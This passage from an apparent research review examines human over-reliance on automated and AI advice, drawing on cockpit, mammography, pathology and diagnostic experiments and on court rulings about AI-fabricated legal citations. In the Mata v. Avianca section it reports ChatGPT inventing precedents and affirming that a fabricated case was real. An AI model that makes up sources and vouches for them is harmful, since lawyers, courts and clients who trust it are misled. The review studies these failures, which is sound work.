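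Their influence index is the expert's final agreement with the AI minus the expert's initial agreement, with both corrected for chance. This is necessary because two people who answered yes or no at random would still agree half the time. In the worked example, if yes and no are equally common, the initial agreement of 76 per cent becomes a score of 0.52, the final agreement of 94 per cent becomes 0.88, and the influence index is 0.36.

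Campagner and colleagues also score two kinds of bias. Their automation-bias score compares the odds of abandoning a correct answer for incorrect advice with the odds of keeping it. Their self-anchoring score compares the odds of keeping an incorrect answer despite correct advice with the odds of correcting it. A score above 1 means the mistake is more common than the correct response. The expert in the worked example would score about 1.35 for automation bias and 0.19 for self-anchoring.

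| | Endoscopy | Spine X-rays | Heart traces (ECG) | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| First answers changed | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Automation-bias score | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring score | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

Clinicians agreed with the AI almost equally often in the knee and spine studies, but its advice changed many more diagnoses in the spine study. The radiologists reading knee scans mostly agreed with the AI because they had already reached the same diagnosis, and they usually ignored its advice when they were wrong and the AI was right. The index of zero probably overstates their independence slightly, since subgroup results range from 0.03 to 0.18. In all four studies, clinicians who were right but received wrong advice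 kept their answer more often than they changed it. Under-reliance was the larger problem in the endoscopy and knee studies.

A high influence index is not necessarily good. In the spine study, the least confident orthopaedists moved furthest towards the AI, with an index of 0.46 against 0.16 for their more confident colleagues, but slightly more of the least confident group's changes worsened the diagnosis than improved it. The result comes from seven people reading 12 images each, so it illustrates a risk in interpreting the index but is too limited to support conclusions about orthopaedists in general.

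Campagner and colleagues add a measure called appropriate influence, which separates good influence from bad by comparing how often people respond well to the advice with how often they would do so by chance. Becoming more confident when the AI confirms a correct answer counts as responding well. A radiologist who was already certain cannot become more confident, which may partly explain the very low score of −0.59 in the knee study. Campagner and colleagues prefer their bias scores to Schemmer's rates partly because the bias formulas use the whole sample, but in the worked example the automation-bias score still depends on how the same 14 cases turned out.

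All four studies used past cases under controlled conditions, and Campagner and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The framework still needs testing outside medicine.

### When there is no answer key

Schemmer's rates can be calculated only if someone can establish who was right. For a disputed verse or a clause like the one in *Snell*, nobody can do this as authoritatively as a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that a conversation with a language model rarely contains just one piece of advice to accept or reject. A user may accept half of an answer, or reject the answer but keep its framing of the question.

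One proposed definition judges reliance by its outcome, so that a person over-relies if they use the model and don't get the result they wanted. This works for a programmer whose code either runs or fails, but it works badly for interpretation. A preacher who wants to move a congregation may do so with a misreading, and the definition wouldn't count that as over-reliance. It would also count someone as over-reliant when they followed good advice and were unlucky.

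Some parts of an interpretation, however, are either right or wrong. A researcher can give an expert a defensible reading supported by a fabricated citation or a mistranslated verb, and see whether the expert notices. This tests how carefully experts check the support for a reading, but not how well they choose between well-supported readings.

A control group can also show how far AI changes people's interpretations when there is no agreed correct answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to label passages from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people read each passage. Without AI, the majority chose about 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 per cent. The number of passages labelled with one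 theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19 out of 200, enough to change what an analyst would conclude about the community. These workers were not specialists, and the AI may have influenced them more because they usually disagreed with one another.

A stricter test would randomise the advice. Half the experts would see an AI argue for one defensible reading of a clause, and half would see it argue for the other. If 70 per cent of the first half and 40 per cent of the second adopted the first reading, the difference in advice would have changed the result by 30 percentage points. Some of those experts may have been persuaded by a good argument, which is appropriate. Giving another group the recommendation without the argument would help show how many simply deferred.

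### Substitutes for an answer key

Researchers need some other standard to judge whether a change was an improvement. One is a blind panel, a group of experts who grade the finished readings without knowing who used AI and without seeing the AI's output. When Schroeder and colleagues used labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as the standard, GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its labels had not changed. Agreement among the panellists would not have exposed the problem, because seeing the same suggestions also made people agree with each other more.

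Even a properly blind panel can mistake the reading its own tradition favours for the correct one, and a majority vote can discard a sound minority reading. The panellists, like the experts who test a system, should come from more than one school of thought. They should grade whether a reading is defensible, not whether they would have chosen it.

Another standard is the quality of the expert's reasons. Graders can check whether the reasons fit the evidence and answer the best argument for a rival reading. This catches experts who reached a reasonable conclusion carelessly, which matters because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The weakness is that a language model can write the reasons too, so fluent reasons may show only that the expert asked for them. Graders therefore need reasons that the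 expert wrote before seeing the AI's, or at least without the AI's on the screen.

Researchers can also count how many readings an expert considered before choosing one. A fall in that number after an office adopts AI would suggest that people are settling on a reading too soon. *The LLM Effect* (2024) describes how this might happen. Its analysts at first questioned the general labels that a language model proposed for their texts, but grew more comfortable with them over time. They said many of the labels matched their own thoughts, which could mean either that the labels were good or that the analysts had stopped looking for others. But the count is easy to inflate, since a model can list ten readings in seconds. It can also miss readings, since an experienced judge may rightly dismiss nine out of ten without writing them down. Someone must also decide when two readings differ enough to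 count separately.

Records of which sources people consulted are harder to inflate. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking whether users open the sources, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI. This correlation does not show that checking the evidence reduced their reliance, because sceptical people may check more. People may also open a source without reading it.

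The most direct test is to ask the expert to defend the result without the AI, much as a doctoral candidate defends a thesis. An examiner can ask why the rival reading fails, or what would change if one fact were different. Someone who only approved the AI's reading will often struggle. But a skilled advocate can defend a position they took on trust, and a careful scholar may forget a reference they had in front of them when they decided. The examiner should therefore let the expert consult the texts and their own notes, and ask mostly about evidence that the AI's answer left out.

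## Recognising over-reliance in pilots and doctors

Researchers in aviation and medicine usually know the right answer, which theology and law lack, so they can plant errors in a system's advice and count how many people follow them. These experiments, and studies of mistakes that systems make on their own, reveal signs of over-reliance, many of which are also visible when nobody knows the right answer.

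### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported what Aviation Today described as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They concentrated mostly on keeping a symbol aligned with a moving target, but they also had to watch a set of gauges and a map, and press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

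The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It did not announce six events that needed a response, and for the other six it recommended a response that the gauges or map contradicted. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment, gives the average results per student.

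| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong recommendations, and only one followed none of them. People without the aid did better only on the events where it failed. The 1999 paper's abstract stresses that they did better, and Aviation Today's account leaves out the last two rows of results. With the aid, each student gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed. If students had behaved the same way at any failure rate, the aid would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on more than about 20 events in 100.

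The aid announced 94 per cent of events and was right in 94 per cent of its recommendations, but the students estimated both figures at about 82 per cent on average. Many of them therefore followed advice from a system they believed was wrong almost one time in five.

Beliefs about the aid still mattered. Students who gave higher estimates of how often it was wrong made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka's commentary mistakenly reverses this result, implying that trust in the aid reduced errors, when the students had estimated how often it failed. Students who said the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

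### Professional pilots

Undergraduates taking part for course credit might have been careless, but *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, although Aviation Today reports that the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

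Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, writes that some pilots also remembered several indicators of fire that had not been there, and used them to justify the shutdown. A real fire would normally have produced those indicators, and the pilots seem to have filled them in from what they knew about fires.

Both results make an expert's work harder to review. A reviewer who questioned the pilots would have heard the right answer about their standards but a convincing false one about what they had checked. A judge or a mufti who remembers looking up a passage that supports an AI's reading could be making the same mistake. Written notes and a record of the sources they opened are better evidence than memory.

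Mosier thinks experience can make this worse. Experienced pilots learn to judge a landing by whether the view from the window looks right. That works well for distances and clouds but badly for electronic displays, on which two very different situations can look almost the same. In 1992 an Airbus crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a mode in which the same setting, "-33", meant 3,300 feet per minute. The pilots misread the display rather than following wrong advice, but the crash shows how a display can look right to experienced pilots even when it shows a fatal error.

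Pilots can also ignore evidence that they feel directly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which an aid indicated whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail. Compared with having no aid, pilots responded correctly more often when the aid was right but did worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Errors by the aid harmed their performance more when it also recommended what to do.

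That fits the earlier finding that automation bias grows when an aid recommends an action. However, Manzey and colleagues did not find this pattern in their own experiment with 56 engineering students. Over-reliance appeared whether the aid only diagnosed a fault, also recommended a repair, or carried out the repair once the student approved it. Restricting an AI system to analysis therefore does not guarantee that people will check its output.

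### Prompts on mammograms

In breast screening, specialists called readers examine mammograms and decide which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection, an older technology than the AI systems that suggest grades, was designed to stop readers overlooking cancers. It marks areas that might be cancer and leaves the reader to interpret them. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reports that the tool reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased some readers' errors on others. Earlier studies had looked at averages and concluded that it either helped or made no difference.

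These were omission errors, and Alberdi and colleagues describe several ways they can happen. A reader who has learned that the tool marks most cancers may search the unmarked areas less carefully. Another reader, who would once have recalled a woman with a slightly suspicious area to be safe, may now wait for the marks and not recall her if none appears. A reader may even reverse a decision to recall because the tool marked nothing, although the procedure forbade this.

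The reader may also dismiss a correct mark on a real cancer if the tool surrounds it with obviously false ones. Checking the false marks takes time, which leaves less for the rest of the image.

Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" because it implies that the reader is at fault. A screening programme can recall only so many women, so a reader whose tool prompts extra recalls has a sensible reason to require stronger evidence before recalling a woman for an unmarked area. Readers could miss unmarked cancers in this way while saying that they mistrusted the tool. When cancers were hard to detect, some readers relied on the tool more than usual because they had nothing better to go on.

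Their account combines results from their own experiments with reasoning about what probably happens. It does not estimate how often each route leads to a missed cancer, so it is more useful as a guide to what a supervisor should look for. It also explains why an average can mislead, since a tool that helps most patients may still increase the risk for an age group or ethnic group whose cancers it often leaves unmarked.

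Software that highlights the relevant passages in a trial record or a collection of fatwas works in much the same way. Its users will probably read the highlighted passages closely and skim the others. To find out whether users still read for themselves, a supervisor should check whether they ever find something important that the software did not highlight.

### Suggested grades and diagnoses

By 2012 there was enough medical research for a systematic review. Goddard and colleagues looked at studies from several specialties and proposed measuring the share of consultations in which wrong advice overturns a clinician's correct judgement, a measure researchers still use. Rosbach and colleagues cite a range of 6 to 11 per cent from the review. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. The five studies they single out date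 from 1999 to 2006 and mostly concerned either-or decisions that did not involve images.

Modern systems offer the conclusion itself. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

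| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America. When the AI suggested a wrong grade, they resisted it much better than their juniors, but still gave the wrong grade more often than the right one. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either other group to follow a suggested grade that was too high, a mistake that can send a healthy woman for unnecessary tests.

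When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A head of department who saw only those cases could not have told a beginner from a veteran. Good results from a junior using a good system are therefore weak evidence that the junior could work alone or would notice if the system failed.

The table does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never graded a mammogram without a suggestion. If the inexperienced group would have graded 60 per cent correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and the right ones raised it by about 20. The 10 correct suggestions at the start may also have led all the radiologists to trust the system, although a new system in a hospital would probably also begin with a run of correct suggestions.

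Language models add explanations to their recommendations, and doctors can choose whether to consult them. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied both features together in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

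Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 per cent with flawed ones.

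These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the adjusted difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. It was probably larger among the physicians who read the recommendations, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show that the training was useless. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less than usual here because the researchers planted the errors themselves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of one possible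 remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians.

### Pathologists working against the clock

Rosbach and colleagues' study of tumour-cell estimates used a working AI system that made its own mistakes. The system was trained on one set of breast cancer images, and the researchers also tested it on images from other sources, including bowel cancer. It was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and substantially wrong on the others. These failures are realistic, since hospitals also use software on samples that differ from its training data.

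Some genetic tests need a sample in which at least 25 per cent of the cells are tumour cells. A laboratory that overestimates the share may get a falsely reassuring result. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true share.

The AI's figure led experts to change their clinical answer in 67 of 560 estimates. In 29 of these the change corrected a mistake, and the other 38 were the reversals described earlier as automation bias. Yet the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points without the AI to 12 with it. A hospital that measured only the average error would have seen an improvement and missed that the AI changed the clinical answer for the worse more often than for the better.

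The experts worked against a 10-second countdown for half of the images. They reversed 19 correct answers with the countdown and 19 without it, but the reversed estimates were wrong by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's figure under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the figure) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without.

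Nineteen reversals in each condition are too few to detect a modest change in frequency, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether the difference in the size of the reversals was statistically significant. The evidence for increased reliance is stronger, because they measured it across almost all the estimates. That reliance may have had some benefit, since the countdown made estimates worse by about 1.7 percentage points without the AI and only 0.5 with it, though this difference could be due to chance. People in a hurry rely on a system partly because it helps them, and they have less time to notice when it doesn't.

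### How over-reliance shows itself

A person can follow wrong advice for several reasons, and each produces different evidence. Manzey and colleagues studied these reasons using a simulated space capsule life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults. Participants could check each diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and flow rates. They had to click on a reading to see it, and it disappeared after 10 seconds, so the researchers knew which readings each participant had looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

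Incomplete checking was the most common problem in earlier experiments with this simulation. Between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not first opened all the readings they needed. In work with texts, the equivalent is a ruling that cites sources nobody opened, or an approval given too quickly for anyone to have read the sources. A log of opened sources can reveal this.

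Other participants opened the right readings, saw that they contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway. A log of what they opened would make them look conscientious. Their over-reliance shows in their reasoning, because they can describe the contrary evidence but cannot explain why the aid's answer should outweigh it. A reviewer could ask a canon lawyer, for example, which canon fits the AI's reading least well and why that canon does not change the result.

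Manzey and colleagues also found that some people looked at contradictory readings without taking them in, an effect they call "looking-but-not-seeing". A reviewer will not easily catch this by checking a log or asking for reasons, since the person sincerely believes the evidence agreed. The pilots' false memories may be a related failure. A reviewer can ask the expert to write down what they find in a source before comparing it with the AI's answer, or check the expert's description against the source.

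Some signs of over-reliance appear only across many decisions. The students in the cockpit experiment were right on 88.7 per cent of events, and their aid was right on 88 per cent. An expert whose accuracy stays that close to the system's may be adding little. Where nobody can measure accuracy, a supervisor can compare the mistakes that come to light. Two people who misquote the same hadith in the same way probably copied it from the same place. If the members of an office never raise an objection that the AI's draft left out, they have probably stopped looking for objections.

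Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are over-relying on AI. Rosbach's experts rated their confidence after each estimate, and their average rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 when they had the AI. Experts who were more confident in an estimate made without the AI later relied on the AI slightly less for that image, while greater confidence in an estimate made with the AI went with having relied on it more. An expert's stated confidence in a reading therefore means little unless they recorded it before seeing the AI's answer.

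### Experience, workload and difficulty

Experience partly protects people from wrong advice. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, compared with 37 points for very experienced radiologists. Rosbach and colleagues divided their experts into four groups by years of practice. Reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each more experienced group, so experts with over 15 years' practice relied on it about 0.18 less than those with under five. However, only two of the 28 experts were in the least experienced group. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an older study by Dreiseitl and Binder, which found that less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a system disagreed.

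The pilots' results are harder to explain, because nearly all of them shut down a healthy engine despite their training. Perhaps experience helps when it gives people their own opinion to compare with the advice. The pathologists had formed their opinions two weeks earlier. The pilots heard the alert first, then drew on their experience to fill in the details that usually accompany a fire. No experiment here tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why expertise can both help people spot a wrong answer and make that answer more believable.

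Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail affected people more strongly than a period of it working well. In the earlier experiments, participants who had never seen the aid fail checked its diagnoses less than those who had. A senior judge who has used an AI system for a month without noticing a mistake may therefore be at more risk of over-relying on it than a clerk who caught one on the first day.

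The evidence on workload is mixed. If people rely on aids to save effort, an aid should make the work feel easier, but Skitka's students found the task equally difficult with and without one. They also followed the moving target no better with the aid, although it gave them less to watch for. Wickens and Dixon, cited by Alberdi and colleagues, argue instead that people under a heavy load knowingly accept an imperfect system's output to save their attention for other tasks. On that view, reliance is a trade-off, and telling people to be more careful will not help unless they also get more time.

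Time pressure more clearly reduces checking. Mosier describes a 2007 experiment in which pilots who saw conflicting indicators took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less accurate.

People can rely too much on automation both when a case is hard and when it seems easy. A hard case leaves them without a firm view of their own, as happened to Alberdi's readers with the less visible cancers. When the work seems easy, they may check less. Students who rated the flight tasks as less difficult followed more of the wrong recommendations. A supervisor who reviews only the hard cases will therefore miss errors in the ones that looked routine.

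### Planted errors and real ones

The systems in these experiments usually have much higher error rates than one a hospital would buy. Their advice was wrong or missing for 12 per cent of events in the cockpit simulation, 30 per cent of the main set of mammograms and half of the cases for one group of physicians in Qazi's trial.

The overall harm depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. If inexperienced radiologists responded as they did in Dratsch's experiment, they would grade about 62 per cent of mammograms correctly with a system that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, and about 77 per cent with one that was wrong 5 per cent of the time. But they might respond differently to a system that fails only once in several hundred cases, because they would have little reason to be wary and little practice at noticing its errors. Real systems may therefore cause fewer errors in total,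 even if each error is more likely to go unnoticed.

The published rates also look further apart than they are, because researchers divide by different totals. Skitka's students followed 65 per cent of wrong recommendations, while Rosbach's experts showed automation bias in 7 per cent of estimates. The 7 per cent is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI was right. Counted the same way, the students' missed events and wrong responses together come to about 6 per cent. A low rate may therefore reflect how rarely the experts had the chance to be misled.

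Nobody in these experiments could harm a patient or crash an aircraft. Dratsch's mammograms dated from 2017 to 2019, Qazi's cases were fictitious, and any engine a pilot shut down was simulated. Real consequences might make people more careful. In Mosier's 1998 study, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But working radiologists also read mammograms for hours, and Dratsch told RSNA that such repetitive work may encourage automation bias. Rosbach's countdown was also a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

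The experiments were also short. The cockpit flights took little more than an hour, and Qazi's physicians had 75 minutes. The experiments show that people will follow wrong advice against evidence they could have checked, but they can't show whether people would lose the ability to check it after years of working this way. Researchers have studied that possibility in endoscopy.

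## Recognising over-reliance in lawyers, judges and public officials

Courts keep a public record of over-reliance that hospitals lack. When a lawyer cites a precedent that a language model invented, the judge who finds out often writes a ruling describing what the lawyer did and what they failed to check. These rulings show how people who read texts for a living come to trust a fabricated one, but not how often this happens.

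### Fabricated citations in court

The first well-known ruling came in Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal precedents. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and made the lawyers write to every judge whose name appeared on a fabricated opinion.

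The case seems to contain both the weak and the strong form of automation bias. At first the lawyers did not look for the decisions anywhere else. Later they relied on ChatGPT even though they knew that the other side could not find the decisions. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. But Castel found that they had acted in bad faith once the court raised the problem, so some of the later conduct may have been an attempt to save face.

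*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases often told judges they had not known AI could invent cases, or had thought the chatbot was something like a legal database. Professional guidance since 2024 has made that excuse much weaker, and penalties have continued. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs after fictitious citations appeared in three filings.

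The English High Court ruled on two such cases together in June 2025, in a judgment known as Ayinde. In the first, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor in the second case had not used AI himself but had relied on research his client did with it, so a supervisor who asked only whether he had used AI would have missed the problem.

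Some people may not notice that they are consulting AI. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report.

Judges have made the same mistake through their staff. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after the parties pointed out errors. Neals's opinion contained quotations that were not in the cases it cited. Wingate's order named parties who were not in the lawsuit and misquoted the state law at issue. According to PYMNTS, each judge later explained that a member of his staff had used AI and that the draft had gone out without the usual review. Each judge trusted a draft because of who had prepared it, without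 knowing that a chatbot had contributed to it.

AI is now common enough in American courts for over-reliance to matter. In a survey covered by Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026), more than 60 per cent of responding federal judges had used an AI tool in their work at least once, and 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily. Only 112 of the 502 judges in the sample responded, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

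### Why a count of caught cases gives no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting these rulings in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, though Charlotin makes a few exceptions at his discretion.

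According to the software company Vaquill AI, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October 2026 (68 per cent) were in the United States, but Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is better because court records there are easier to get. Many of the people in the database are not lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026, and the Guardian found that people representing themselves were responsible for most of that year's AI errors. A tenant who trusts a chatbot's account of housing law may have no training that would help her doubt it, so many of these cases provide little evidence about experts.

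A case enters the database only if someone uses AI to prepare a filing, the AI invents something, the filer misses it, somebody else notices, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the ruling. Nobody knows how many filings drop out at each step. Charlotin logged 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026. If courts noticed and described half of all filings with invented material, those cases would represent about 750 filings. If they did so for one in fifty, the total would be nearly 19,000. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings prepared with AI, which courts do not record.

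The same problem affects the trend. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. He attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, and he thinks the total is small "all things considered". He may be right on both points, but filers may also be checking more, or judges may no longer think every invented citation deserves a written ruling. Recent counts can still rise, because some rulings take months to reach the database.

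Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent of the citations from early versions were false, compared with 1.2 per cent from the best 2024 version and 6.6 per cent from GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. The newest model tested is a year older than the latest models, so the results do not contradict Charlotin's explanation, but they show that a newer model can produce a higher share of false citations than an older one.

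### Real cases with false descriptions

A lawyer who confirms that every cited case exists can still misstate the law in a filing. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking the AI tools of two legal databases whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. A tool might answer that the state's courts were split and cite a real case for the conditions under which they recognise it, but the case would not say what the tool claimed.

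Correcting a visible fault can hide the underlying error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in his brief. Anyone checking the revised brief for false quotations would have found none.

People who use specialist legal tools still need to read the cases. A tool attached to a trusted database may look as reliable as the database. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites tests in which commercial legal research systems that retrieve real documents still gave false or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 per cent of questions. Those systems are now old, but in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

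### Trials with law students and judges

Court rulings describe only failures, but controlled trials also show what lawyers gain from AI, and those gains have grown. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported the first randomised trial, in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and unevenly.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two later systems: o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering, and Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves legal sources. Both improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50 to 130 per cent in five of six tasks. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that 127 students were trained to use the tools, then each completed two assignments with each system and two without AI.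 Graders did not know which assignments used AI.

*Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, which makes the AI tool Vincent, reports 11 hallucinations in work that students did with o1-preview. Students who used Vincent had fewer hallucinations than both the o1-preview users and students who worked without AI. Eleven in roughly 250 assignments is a low rate, but it counts only the hallucinations that students left in. Nobody can calculate how often students over-relied on the model without knowing how many they found and removed.

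A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota came closer to showing over-reliance. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz gave about 100 law students an unfamiliar subject, restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it is sold. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks. The students first had up to 75 minutes to summarise the law from five sources, and half the students used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then, without AI, they all answered six questions from memory and spent up to an hour writing a memo that applied the law to a client's problem. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

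Using AI improved students' first memos by 50 to 70 per cent, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and the students who used it also did better on the client's problem. They could consult their first memo while working on the problem, so a better memo may explain part of their advantage.

In the final task, weak memos often improved but some strong ones got worse. Over-reliance would look like this in writing, with a student who has a sound argument accepting a smoother but poorer one. But chance could produce a similar pattern. Some memos score highly because the grader was generous, and these tend to score lower the second time whatever the student does. Everyone revised with AI, so there was no comparison group to measure how large that effect was. The 20-minute limit may also have left students too little time to compare the two versions properly.

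*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in working courts and randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The trial used JudgeGPT, an assistant built on GPT-4 models and a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. One group of 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

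Judges with the specific training each submitted about 212 more prompts than judges without access, while those with the general course submitted 25 more. Districts with the median share of trained judges resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. The figures on cases and appeals compare districts, so they are less reliable than the figures on use, which compare individual judges.

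Mehmood and colleagues measured the quality of judgments by having GPT compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the training. GPT rated the later opinion better about 59 per cent of the time for judges with access and specific training, and 42 per cent for judges without access. As a check, two Pakistani lawyers also assessed opinions, and they agreed with GPT 71 per cent of the time and with each other 73 per cent. The comparison covered clarity, facts, reasoning and overall legal quality. An opinion could do well on these and still rest on a misread precedent. Reversals on appeal might expose such an error, but they will take years to appear.

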